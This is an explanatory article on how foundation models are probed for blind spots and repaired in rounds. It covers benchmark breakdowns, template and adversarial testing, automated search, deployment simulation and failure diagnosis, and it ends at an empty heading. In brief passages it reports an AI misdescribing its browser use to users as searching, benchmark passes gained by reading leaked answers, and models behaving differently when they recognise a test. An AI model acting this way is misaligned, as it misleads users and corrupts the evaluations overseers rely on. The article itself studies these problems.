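# Building, Testing and Repairing Foundation Models in Rounds: How Blind Spots Are Found and Fixed

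## How foundation models are built, tested and repaired in rounds

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on such models. Training produces their abilities, which nobody programs one by one, but it also leaves gaps that developers often discover only afterwards. Developers therefore work in rounds. They build a model, look for things it cannot do, train it further to fix those faults, and test it again.

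K2-Horizon is a family of six language models that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026. On long tasks, two of the smaller models fell into endless repetition. The developers collected the looping outputs, made training examples from them and briefly trained the models on them (K2 Team, 2026, *K2-Horizon*). When they tested again, the loops had almost disappeared, scores on standard tests had stayed flat, and scores on long computer tasks had risen.

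### The stages of training

K2-Horizon is a good basis for comparison because its developers published nearly everything about how they built it, including the training data, logs and intermediate versions, which makers of large models rarely do. The figures below are for the largest of the six models, which has about 375 billion parameters (the numbers that are adjusted during training).

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages. About 10 trillion of those tokens were machine-generated. This stage accounts for most of a model's knowledge and most of its computing cost. A team cannot repeat it for every fault that turns up later, so it has to get the main choices right beforehand. The K2 Team fitted its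 learning rates on small models and chose its data mix by predicting test scores for a full-sized run.

Even so, the run did not go smoothly. The team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at one point in training, about every 250 steps. Forty times, the team went back past the latest checkpoint to an older one, nearly always because the prediction error had suddenly jumped. Checkpoints also help with repair because they let a team compare the model before and after a change, and undo the change.

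Mid-training continues the same training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, here about 1.9 trillion tokens. The data shift toward the skills the finished model will need: working through long documents, reasoning, writing code, and acting as an agent, which means using tools over many steps. The K2 Team also used this stage to increase how much text the model can take in at once, from about 8,000 tokens to more than 500,000.

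Everything after that is post-training, where most repairs happen. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. It suits any behaviour that a person or another model can demonstrate, and the K2 Team took most of its demonstrations from two other developers' open models. Preference training uses pairs of outputs, one better than the other, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. The team used this method to repair the repetition loops. Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model a task but no answer to copy. In the K2 Team's version, the model makes a batch of attempts at the task, a verifier (a program or a second model) scores each one, and training makes the attempts that score above the batch's average more likely.

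Post-training of the largest model took 13.3 days, 4.7 for reinforcement learning (RL) and 8.6 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Many recipes put SFT before RL, but the K2 Team put it last because it first wanted to know what RL would leave undone. It trained separate copies of the model by RL in five domains, merged them into one, tested the result, and aimed the SFT at the gaps the tests revealed. The SFT used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the pretraining total.

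One of those gaps concerned the harness, the software that gives a model instructions and tools. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, and its harness requires every reply to be in a fixed format. Before the last round, the model had never trained on sessions from that harness. It sent 3.26 unreadable replies per attempt, and when a command stalled, it tended to interrupt repeatedly instead of waiting. After the round, it sent 0.11 unreadable replies per attempt, the repeated interruptions had nearly stopped, and the pass rate had risen from 46.1% to 70.2%. A later audit attributed 24 of the 500 passes to shortcuts such as reading a leaked answer. Counting those as failures would lower the pass rate to 66.9%. The same round also included demonstrations from many other domains, so training on the harness doesn't account for all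 of the rise.

Developers can choose the order of the stages, and the K2 Team uses RL, SFT and testing as needed. Users' feedback on each release starts the next round.

### Blind spots, probes and patches

In four words the procedure is build, probe, patch, iterate. One pass through it, including the check at the end, is a round.

A blind spot is a class of inputs on which a model fails systematically without its developers knowing. A single odd error does not count, because there is nothing general to repair. Machine-learning researchers use a similar term, "unknown unknown", which Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) defines as an example where a model is confident and wrong. Teams often look for errors by having a person review the cases on which the model is unsure, which misses confident errors. Blind spots also include failures such as repetition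 loops, where there is no answer for the model to be confident about.

A probe is a test input, or a set of them, made to find or confirm a blind spot. (Researchers also use the word for a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, which is a different thing.)

A patch is any change meant to remove a blind spot, most often further training on data or tasks aimed at it. The term comes from software, and *Foundation Model Engineering* (Ran, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison by treating the data and the network's design as source code and training as the compiler. The paper also reports that OpenAI was updating its models every two weeks on average, compared with nine to ten weeks for the core of the Linux operating system. Unlike a programmer's edit to particular lines of code, further training changes numbers that the model also uses for other tasks, so a patch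 can break something that worked before. Engineers call this a regression.

A micro-task is a small, narrowly specified training task whose result can be checked and scored. In K2-Horizon, some micro-tasks required an answer that followed one to five rules about things such as length, keywords and capital letters, and a program gave credit in proportion to the number of rules followed. "Micro-task" can also mean a small online job that pays a crowd worker a few cents. Workers doing these jobs supplied many of the early probes and many of the labels used as correct answers for models.

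### Where the cycle came from

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) was an early attempt to search for blind spots deliberately, and it relied on this kind of paid work. The researchers wanted to find the errors of a classifier that helped advertisers avoid web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any, so checking pages at random rarely turns up one that the classifier missed. If the classifier correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a checker has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it missed, and will also see about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged. The researchers instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for a page that fooled the classifier.

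The rules took several tries to get right. At first, workers sometimes waited hours for a result and could not tell whether they were doing well. Once they got instant feedback, they submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easy to find, and some workers cheated. The final version had separate tasks for finding harmless pages that the classifier flagged and harmful pages that it missed, and it paid a larger bonus when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

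With those rules, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% in the usual check, a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's levels of confidence. For another classifier, which looked for adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. These percentages slightly overstate the method's success, since workers could see the classifier's verdict before deciding what to submit. More importantly, the classifier had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found, and a new model trained on some of these errors could sort the rest with fairly high accuracy, which showed that they formed patterns. Attenberg and colleagues left open whether retraining on the errors would fix the original classifier, and warned that too many big mistakes in the training data can wreck learning. Nine years later, a public contest called CATS4ML rewarded people for finding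 pictures that image classifiers got wrong, as *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* documents.

Tesla found and fixed its neural network's errors in a repeated process that Andrej Karpathy, who led the carmaker's AI work, called a data engine. The company built a dataset, trained the network on it, deployed the network, identified where it made mistakes, and added those cases to the training set. "You spin this data engine loop over and over," Karpathy said, in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019).

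*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla's engineers dealt with stop signs half hidden by leaves. They noticed that the boxes the system drew around these signs flickered. They trained a detector for hidden signs on images they already had, then sent it out to the fleet to collect similar pictures. The cars sent back tens of thousands, and the engineers retrained the system on them. By 2021, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Tesla's cars were running 221 hand-written triggers to pick out scenes worth collecting. New models ran in "ghost mode", making predictions without controlling the car, and engineers turned wrong predictions into permanent tests for later versions. The fleet gave Tesla a large supply of real examples of a rare case, which was hard to get in the hate-speech contest.

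This habit is part of a broader approach called data-centric AI, which holds that a team gains more by working on its data than by redesigning its model. Ré and Arora (2022), in *Foundation Models are Entering their Data-Centric Era*, trace their part in it to Snorkel, a late-2010s project that gave people programming tools for creating training data. Specialists had once put their knowledge into a model by designing its inputs by hand. Deep learning automated that work, leaving training data as the way for people to add their knowledge. They argue that when good models are easy to get, the data distinguish one system from another. They expected foundation models to follow the same path, though they called much of this conjecture.

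The term "foundation model" comes from a 2021 Stanford University report, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues' *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which defines it as any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The report describes such models as unfinished and generally not fit for direct use, and notes that every adapted model inherits the defects of the one it was built on. A blind spot in the base model can thus reappear in many products. A repair to the base could reach them all, but only if firms that fine-tuned an older version also update their own models, which Ran and colleagues think will be hard to do cheaply.

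Blind spots are also harder to find in general models. Tesla's engineers knew that a car has to recognise stop signs, but nobody can list in advance everything people will ask a chatbot to do.

### Progress one domain at a time

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and leading advocate of data-centric AI, described how this works in practice in a letter to readers of the weekly newsletter *The Batch*. The letter opened issue 332, *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3, Runway’s Interactive Worlds, Disney’s Alliance With OpenAI* (December 17, 2025), and also has its own page, titled *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*.

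Ng grants that language models are far more general than earlier systems, which each did one job, such as predicting house prices or playing chess. That generality came from training on the public web. Once developers had used nearly all the open text on it, progress became harder and more piecemeal. If a laboratory wants its model to know a particular programming language, or a corner of medicine or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text on it, then clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a skill such as using a web browser, they may have to build many "RL gyms", simulated environments in which the model practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng writes that people generalise far more widely from far less material, for reasons nobody fully understands. Ng still expected piecemeal work to bring rapid progress, helped by the models' limited ability to generalise.

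The letter contains no measurements, and its examples of what models could not yet do date from the end of 2025. But the approach it describes was still in use eleven months later, when the K2 Team prepared separate data for search, tool use, browsing, handling files and declining to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. The team's results give some idea of how far training in one domain carries over to another. The five rounds of domain RL and the merger raised the score on Terminal-Bench from 37.8% to 46.1%, although the RL had included no tasks related to that test. The other 24 points came in the last round, when the model first had sessions from the test's own harness to imitate.

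## Finding what a model cannot do

Before a team can make training data for a model's weak domains, it has to find them. The easiest place to look is the test results it already has. Searching for new questions that the model gets wrong takes more work, but it can reveal failures that no existing test covers.

### Breaking a benchmark score down by skill

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. Teams usually report the result as one number, which can hide large differences. On MATH, a set of competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometric figures. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, describe a method that finds such differences automatically:

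1. A language model reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase naming the skill it requires, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles".
2. Software turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. It uses these numbers to split the questions into groups, then splits each group again, until it has a tree that runs from the whole benchmark down to single questions. A language model names each branch by summarising the skills below it.
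3. At each branch, a statistical test checks whether the model's accuracy is clearly below a threshold that the user has chosen.
4. The method lists the branches that are clearly below it. This list is the weakness profile.

The test in step 3 gives the probability of a score this low if the model's true accuracy were equal to the threshold. A probability below 5% counts as evidence of weakness. If the threshold is 60%, a score of about 54% counts as evidence of weakness on a skill with 200 questions. With 20 questions, the model would have to get 7 or fewer right. With 5, the smallest number EvalTree accepts by default, it would have to get every one wrong. The method can therefore easily miss a weakness in a skill that has few questions in the benchmark.

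A model can do badly on algebra as a whole but well on its basic operations, in which case the label "algebra" is too broad to guide a repair. EvalTree therefore lists a skill as weak only if the skill and all its sub-skills with enough questions (at least 20 by default) are clearly below the threshold. Otherwise, it continues down the tree.

Running many tests produces false alarms. If the model's true accuracy is exactly at the threshold on 200 skills, up to ten of them will look weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for this, and leave users to account for it when setting the threshold. A team should therefore retest each listed weakness on new questions before paying for a repair.

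The method is cheap because the language model labels each question only once, no matter how many weaknesses the team wants to list. Two rival methods cost about 8 and 20 times as much in language model use to find 20 weaknesses on MATH.

Sometimes the scoring is at fault rather than the model. Zeng and colleagues also applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On one group of requests, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. Many of those requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused, so fixing this apparent weakness would have made GPT-4 worse.

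### Writing tests from templates

EvalTree can only sort questions that a benchmark already contains. To go further, somebody has to write new ones. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a way of doing this from software engineering. Their tool, CheckList, takes a tester through a list of basic language abilities, such as vocabulary, negation and the order of events, and suggests up to three kinds of test for each:

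- **Minimum functionality:** simple examples with known answers.
- **Invariance:** a change that should make no difference, such as swapping one city's name for another.
- **Directional expectation:** a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message to an airline should not make a model rate the message as more positive.

Invariance and directional tests don't need labeled answers, so a tester can run them on any text. To create many test sentences, the tester writes a template, a sentence with gaps, and software fills the gaps with every combination of words from prepared lists. Lists of ten negations, twenty verbs and thirty nouns produce 6,000 sentences.

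The researchers tried CheckList on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services failed between 90% and 100% of the time. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, had similar scores on a standard benchmark for the same task, 92.7% and 94.8%, but BERT failed on 85% of these sentences and RoBERTa on 7%.

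CheckList also helped people who knew their model well. The team behind one commercial service used it to find new bugs, even though they had tested the service extensively and customers were already using it. In a second study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

The main drawback is that a person has to think of each template. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, handed part of that work to a language model. In their system, AdaTest, the model proposes tests and a person checks and organises them, which steers the model's next proposals. They found that, across eight tasks, AdaTest made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than existing methods did. But a template tests only the idea behind it, so those 6,000 sentences about negation would not show whether a model can handle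 sarcasm.

### Paying people to defeat the model

The 2011 hate-speech contest gave people a target and let them choose how to reach it. Dynabench, a website that Facebook's AI researchers opened in 2020, used the same idea to build benchmarks. People wrote inputs for a live model and saw at once whether they had fooled it. Other people then checked that each successful input had a clear right answer. The inputs that passed became training and test data for the next model, which people then tried to fool.

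A probe written by a contestant takes more work than one made from a template, because one person has to invent it and at least one more has to check it. Contestants also miss failures that are outside their own knowledge or that appear only after hours of work, such as the repetition loops in K2-Horizon.

A collection of successful attacks is also a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI keeps sets of real prompts on which its earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well results on these prompts predicted the behaviour of new models after release. For kinds of misbehaviour that had become at least 1.5 times more or less common, the results predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

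### Searching automatically

Software can test a model on far more inputs than people can, but it needs a way to choose them. Testing only variations of known failures misses other kinds of failure, while testing only new topics finds isolated errors and no patterns. ProbeLLM, the system that Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *PROBELLM*, divides a fixed budget between the two approaches.

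One method starts from the questions in an existing benchmark. A language model that can search the web and run code writes new questions and works out the answers. In "macro" mode, it sees a sample of the topics covered so far and must write questions about other topics. In "micro" mode, it takes one question and changes details, such as the names in it. The model under test then answers the new questions, and another language model compares those answers with the correct ones.

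Each new question becomes a branch of the question it came from, so the search grows a tree. To choose where the tree should grow next, ProbeLLM uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. It gives each question a score:

score = f/n + β × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has grown the tree from that question, f is the number of those attempts that produced a failure, and N is the number of visits to the question one level up. The first term favours parts of the tree where the model often fails. The second favours parts the search has hardly tried, and the constant β sets the weight of this second term.

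Suppose one question has led to 6 failures in 10 attempts and another has led to 1 failure in 2 attempts, after 14 visits to the question above them. With β at 1, their scores are 1.11 and 1.65, so the search explores the second question, which has been tried less. With β at 0.1, the scores are 0.65 and 0.61, so the search returns to the first question, a known weakness.

Afterwards, a language model describes what went wrong in each failure, and software groups the failures by kind of error as well as topic. To define a group, ProbeLLM compares failures at its edge with similar questions that the tested model got right, which helps show where the weakness stops.

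Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM's groups of failures with those they got by clustering failures on existing benchmarks. ProbeLLM found 19 groups against 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 against 6 for Ministral 14B, 11 against 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 10 against 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. For Llama, both sets of groups held about 240 failures, so ProbeLLM had found more kinds of failure among a similar number of failures.

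A test case cost less than $0.10. But between 32% and 51% of the failures, depending on the model, fitted into no group and were counted as noise. For Llama the figure was 37%, compared with 61% and 77% for two earlier automated methods.

The search covers only questions with a checkable answer, so it misses faults of tone or judgement. Llama got 86% of the questions generated from one benchmark wrong, but the search deliberately targeted Llama's weak areas, so this figure is not its overall error rate. Newer models are also harder to search. Across successive GPT and Mistral models, Huang and colleagues found that failures became concentrated in fewer and tighter groups, some in specialised topics such as the hyperfine splitting of atomic energy levels.

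### Learning from use

Users send inputs that no tester thought of, and logs of real use show which of these are common. But users run into the failures first, somebody has to decide which logged answers were wrong, and the logs may contain private information.

OpenAI's deployment simulation uses past conversations to find faults in a new model before its release. The researchers take recent conversations, strip out personal details, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write one in its place. Language models then search the new replies for known and unknown kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

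GPT-5.1 tended to use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI discovered this blind spot, known as "calculator hacking", only after the release, but an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it beforehand.

The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts on the same changes. Its predictions of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were only about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, because many rates had hardly moved. The simulation did better than that assumption on the rates that changed.

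Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they do not look like tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and 5.1% of replayed ones. The figure for ordinary benchmarks was almost 100%. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a benchmark can miss the fault a team is looking for.

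The main study left out business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, and it replayed only one reply at a time.

### Confirming that a failure is systematic

A single failure may be an accident, whichever method found it. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reworded multiple-choice questions that the open model Qwen3-32B had answered correctly, and presented the answer options in four different orders. Thirty-two rewordings led to an error in at least one order, but 28 of them did so in only one order and none in all four. Someone who had tested only one order might have concluded that the model could not handle a certain phrasing, when the error also depended on the order of the options.

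To rule out such accidents, a team can write new probes for each suspected fault. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that does this for small language models already in use. The agent groups logged failures and sets aside those that training cannot fix, such as failures caused by a badly designed prompt. For each remaining group, it writes inputs meant to trigger the suspected fault and runs the deployed model on them before training anything.

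The agent chooses its probes according to the weakness it suspects. If the model seems to confuse two labels, the agent writes inputs close to the boundary between them. If long inputs seem to be the problem, it takes short inputs that the model handled correctly and lengthens them until the model fails. If the model seems to miss certain kinds of names, the agent writes examples that contain them.

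In one trial, the agent worked on a model that sorted users' requests into 30 types and had got 453 of 2,999 wrong. Of 40 misread questions about flight status, it had labelled 39 as questions about the time. Many flight questions begin with "how long", which suggests that the model was reacting to those words. A good set of probes would include new flight questions that begin with "how long" and others that don't. If the model failed only on the "how long" questions, that would confirm the explanation.

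The number of probes also matters, because a few errors in a small set can occur by chance. A model that gets 5% of ordinary inputs wrong will make two or more errors on 20 of them 26% of the time, so two errors in 20 probes are weak evidence of a blind spot. Four or more errors are much stronger evidence, since they would occur only 1.6% of the time. Even so, a team that checks 60 unfounded suspicions, counting four or more errors in 20 probes as confirmation, should expect to confirm about one by chance.

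Pioneer Agent adds the failing probes to its training data. This saves work, but the team then needs new probes to test whether the repair succeeded.

### What a clean result proves

Often a set of probes finds nothing. How much that proves depends on how many there were. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent probes all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

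p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A model that passes 300 probes without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1%. If the rate were any higher, a run of 300 passes would happen less than 5% of the time. A service with a million requests a day could therefore pass this test and still fail 10,000 times a day. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of probes, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out rates above one in a million, a team would need about three million probes without a failure.

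The formula assumes that the verifier catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

It also assumes that the probes are independent, and probes from the same template usually are not. If a tester makes 300 probes from ten templates, and all the probes from each template pass or fail together, the tester has only ten independent results, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

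### Forecasting rare failures

Few teams can run millions of probes for every fault they worry about. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from each probe by measuring how close the model came to failing. Because a model's answers to the same question vary, a question it nearly always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call this chance the question's elicitation probability. They measure it by repeated sampling or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.

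Much of the risk often comes from the few worst questions. The more questions people ask, the worse the worst one is likely to be, and the researchers found that this happens in a fairly regular way. Write the elicitation probability as 10⁻ᵏ, so that k is 6 for a chance of one in a million. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, k for the worst question shrinks by roughly the same factor. (In the paper's terms, −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions.)

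Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a k of 6 and the worst of 1,000 has a k of 4. If k keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 questions and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 questions should produce the harmful answer about 1.7% of the time. A team can make this forecast without having seen any harmful answers. In practice, the method fits the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so a few unusual questions can distort the forecast.

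Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimating risk is worse for safety than overestimating it, and across all the settings they tried, the method underestimated the worst question's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

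Small chances of harm also add up. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 100,000 questions, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, although no single question looks dangerous.

Another way to measure rare failures is to make them more common first. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights each one by how likely the real model would have been to give it. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000 for a given question. By the 3/n rule, 500 samples from the real model with no failures would only rule out failure rates above 0.6%.

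### When users differ from testers

The 3/n limit and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues both assume that the test questions resemble what users will ask. Suppose a model fails on 20% of questions in Welsh and on no others. If one test question in 1,000 is in Welsh, a team that runs 300 probes has a 94% chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the failure rate is at most 1%. If the product then becomes popular in Wales and a tenth of its users write in Welsh, the true rate rises to 2%. Extrapolating from the ten worst questions in the test set would not help, because probably none of them would be in Welsh.

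Williams and colleagues measured how much the choice of conversations matters by replaying both OpenAI's recent traffic and WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from recent traffic were off by an average factor of 1.75, and those from WildChat by 2.44. An outside auditor can therefore learn something from old public data, but less than the developer can from its own logs.

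The largest error had a different cause. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, including how web tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Testing a model in software that differs from the real product can therefore cause larger errors than using slightly outdated questions.

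These results come from successive versions of one product, whose users probably changed little from one release to the next. A more capable model or a new tool may lead people to ask for things they had never tried, and attackers change their methods on purpose. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under such changes. They suggest continuing to measure after release, when the questions come from actual users.

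## Working out the cause of a failure and choosing the repair

Once a team has confirmed a blind spot, it has to work out why the model fails. Suppose a company's assistant keeps giving wrong answers about whether staff may send customer files to outside suppliers. Any of these faults could be responsible:

- The training data never contained the rule.
- The model picked up the rule in training but cannot produce it without a hint.
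- The model can state the rule but does not apply it to the case in the question.
- Some training examples follow the current rule and others follow an older one.
- The training examples are correct, but there are too few of them to have much effect.
- The answers are right, but the scoring program cannot read their format.
- The software that prepares text for the model breaks up a supplier's name in a way the model handles badly.
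- The test is faulty, for instance because its answer key is out of date.

Training on more documents about the rule would help if the model had never seen the rule, but it wouldn't fix an outdated answer key. It could make the model worse if the new documents repeated the contradiction between the old rule and the current one.

### One weakness, several states of knowledge

Wrong answers alone do not show whether a model lacks a fact, cannot recall it or does not use it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used extra probes to tell these cases apart in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*. They worked with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 1,000 of a company's internal Chinese-language documents about security and compliance. A multiple-choice question tested whether the model could recognise a fact, and a fill-in-the-blank question tested whether it could recall the fact. Longer questions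 tested whether it could understand, reason from or apply groups of related facts.

When the model failed to recall a fact, it could still recognise it in 37.8% of cases. When it failed to apply knowledge, it could neither recognise nor recall the facts involved in 29.1% of cases, and could recall them in full in another 13.3%. Teaching the facts again makes sense for the first group but would probably not help the second, unless the question also needed a fact that nobody had tested.

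Jiang and colleagues give a short proof of this observation. Suppose that two states of the model's knowledge, z and z′, both produce the observed weakness w. Let A\*(z) be the set of repairs with the largest expected improvement in state z, and let A\*(z′) be the corresponding set for z′. If the two sets have no repair in common, no rule based only on w can be right for both states, because it has to choose the same repair in each.

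As an invented example, suppose reading material raises the score by 20 points when the model lacks the facts, but by only 2 when it has the facts and doesn't apply them. Practice cases raise it by 3 points in the first state and 16 in the second. If the two states are equally common, always using reading material gains 11 points on average and always using practice cases gains 9.5, while checking the state first and choosing the better repair for it gains 18.

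Describing a weakness in finer detail does not identify its cause. A skill tree like EvalTree's might narrow a weakness from "compliance" to "rules on outside suppliers", but the team still wouldn't know whether the model lacks those rules or fails to apply them.

The proof assumes that no single repair is best in both states, and it doesn't quantify how much worse the results would be with the wrong repair. Practice cases that also state the relevant facts might work well enough in both states, in which case a team could skip the diagnosis. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether diagnosis is worth the effort.

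Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of choosing repairs and scored the results on 600 handwritten questions about the company documents. A language model did the scoring, and its pass or fail verdicts matched human ones on 96 of 100 sampled answers. Before any training, the model scored 17.41. The repaired versions scored as follows:

| How the researchers chose the training | Score |
|---|---|
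| At random | 29.33 |
| All the data at once, with no selection | 50.50 |
| By weakness alone | 53.75 |
| By weakness and a state estimated once, at the start | 39.00 |
| By weakness and a state estimated again after each update | 58.92 |

Using the model's state as well as its weakness added 5.17 points. The state was a profile of the whole model, recording whether training had included the facts and how well the model recognised, recalled, understood, reasoned from and applied them. The weakness determined which facts to work on, and the profile helped determine what kind of training to use. The experiment therefore supports checking a model's general condition before choosing a repair, but it does not test a separate diagnosis for each weakness. It also covers only one small model and one set of documents, and with 600 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by two points.

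The drop to 39.00 is more striking, since an outdated estimate of the state did much more harm than having none. The estimate became outdated because the state changes during training, often without any visible effect on the weakness. Jiang and colleagues looked at groups of facts whose application questions the model failed both before and after the first update. In 57.1% of these groups, the pattern of recognition and recall had changed, and the share in which the model could recall every tested fact had risen from 12.2% to 40.9%. Some of the changes may be chance variation in the model's answers, but a rise that large suggests that for many groups the model now needed practice in using the facts rather than more exposure to them. A team that looked only at the application score would have seen no progress and might have repeated the first repair.

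### From symptom to fault

The probes for recognition and recall are reliable only if the training labels, the answer format and the test itself are sound. *ABot-ER* (2026) describes a procedure that checks those too. ABot-ER is a model for robots that interprets camera images, plans tasks, and picks the points in an image where a robot should grasp or place something. In this procedure, an AI coding agent reads the model's scores, errors and training logs, then proposes a cause and a change to the training data. Ordinary programs check the new data before any of it is used for training. The table gives five of the team's diagnoses.

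| Symptom | Check | Fault | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test software cannot read the answers | Compare the answers and the training labels with the required format | Format | Rebuild the labels if they break the format, and add no new examples |
| One planning score is suspiciously high | Trace the training data to its sources and look for test material | Contaminated test | Remove those sources |
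| Planning scores are low, although every planned action is allowed | See whether another planning test agrees | Missing examples | Add complete plans that worked when replayed in a simulator |
| A pointing score is low, although the format is correct | Compare a second pointing test and inspect the labels | Contradictory labels | Keep only labels tied to a verified target area |
| A whole ability lags, although its labels have passed their checks | Count how often training includes each group of examples | Too little exposure | Raise the share of those examples and leave the labels alone |

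When the model scores low on one test, the ABot-ER team checks for the same trend in other tests of that ability before concluding that the model lacks it, because training aimed at a single test may only teach the model that test's quirks. If an ability has only one test, the team examines the individual errors. On a video test, for example, the errors clustered in questions about the order of events and recovery from failures. The model did better on questions about what was in the picture, so the team added video questions rather than more still images.

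One failure can also have several causes. In a planning case, the model's first six actions all succeeded, but the task remained unfinished because the plan didn't include putting the object down. Later replies were unreadable because a repetitive description of the scene kept them from completing the required format. The team's repair combined complete plans, examples of recovering from errors, shorter descriptions and labels that the software could read.

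High scores need checking too. In one round the model scored 100 on a test of planning household tasks, but its scores on two other planning tests didn't rise similarly. The team found that a program had summarized the scores when only 12 of the 300 results were in, all of them successes. The score over all 300 was 27. That figure was also unreliable, because the training data included material from the test.

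This checking takes less computing time than training on a wrong guess. The two training jobs that produced the released model took about 826 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), excluding data preparation and testing.

### When more data hides the real fault

The ABot-ER team's work on pointing shows how a partly correct diagnosis can mislead. In the earliest round, the model averaged 50.58 on two pointing tests. Nobody had set a share for pointing data, so the amount in training depended on what the sources contained. After the team raised the share to about 15% of the training material, the average rose to 57.39.

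The test scores give reason to doubt that the model had simply needed more examples. On VABench-P, one of the two tests, checkpoints from the same training run scored from 8.58 to 53.75. The original pretrained model had scored 24.85, so some checkpoints did worse than a model with none of this training.

VABench-P requires exactly eight points, with coordinates from 0 to 1. The training labels followed three different conventions:

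- Some older data used coordinates from 0 to 1,000, with eight points in each answer.
- Rewritten data used coordinates from 0 to 1, but only one point.
- The format of the official test used coordinates from 0 to 1 and eight points.

The labels used different coordinate scales, so the middle of an image might be 500, 500 in one label and 0.5, 0.5 in another. Some labels also marked the middle of the target, while others marked the end of a movement or the path of an arm or hand. In one recorded answer, all eight points were in the correct format but none fell inside the target area, so fixing only the format would not have corrected that error.

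The team converted all coordinates to a 0-to-1 scale, wrote the labels in the format each test required, and kept only the labels tied to a verified target area. Afterwards, the checkpoints scored between 64.54 and 68.00.

These figures come from an earlier line of development, not the released model. The team also changed the format and the targets together, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. However, scores were again stable in two later runs on data with consistent labels, varying by 2.33 and 3.00 points after the early part of training.

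A team that had tested only its best checkpoint would have recorded 53.75, more than double the pretrained model's score, and missed the problem. Testing several checkpoints takes little compute compared with another training run. Large swings in score between checkpoints can be a sign of conflicting labels, although an unsuitable learning rate can also cause them.

### When the model never receives the letters

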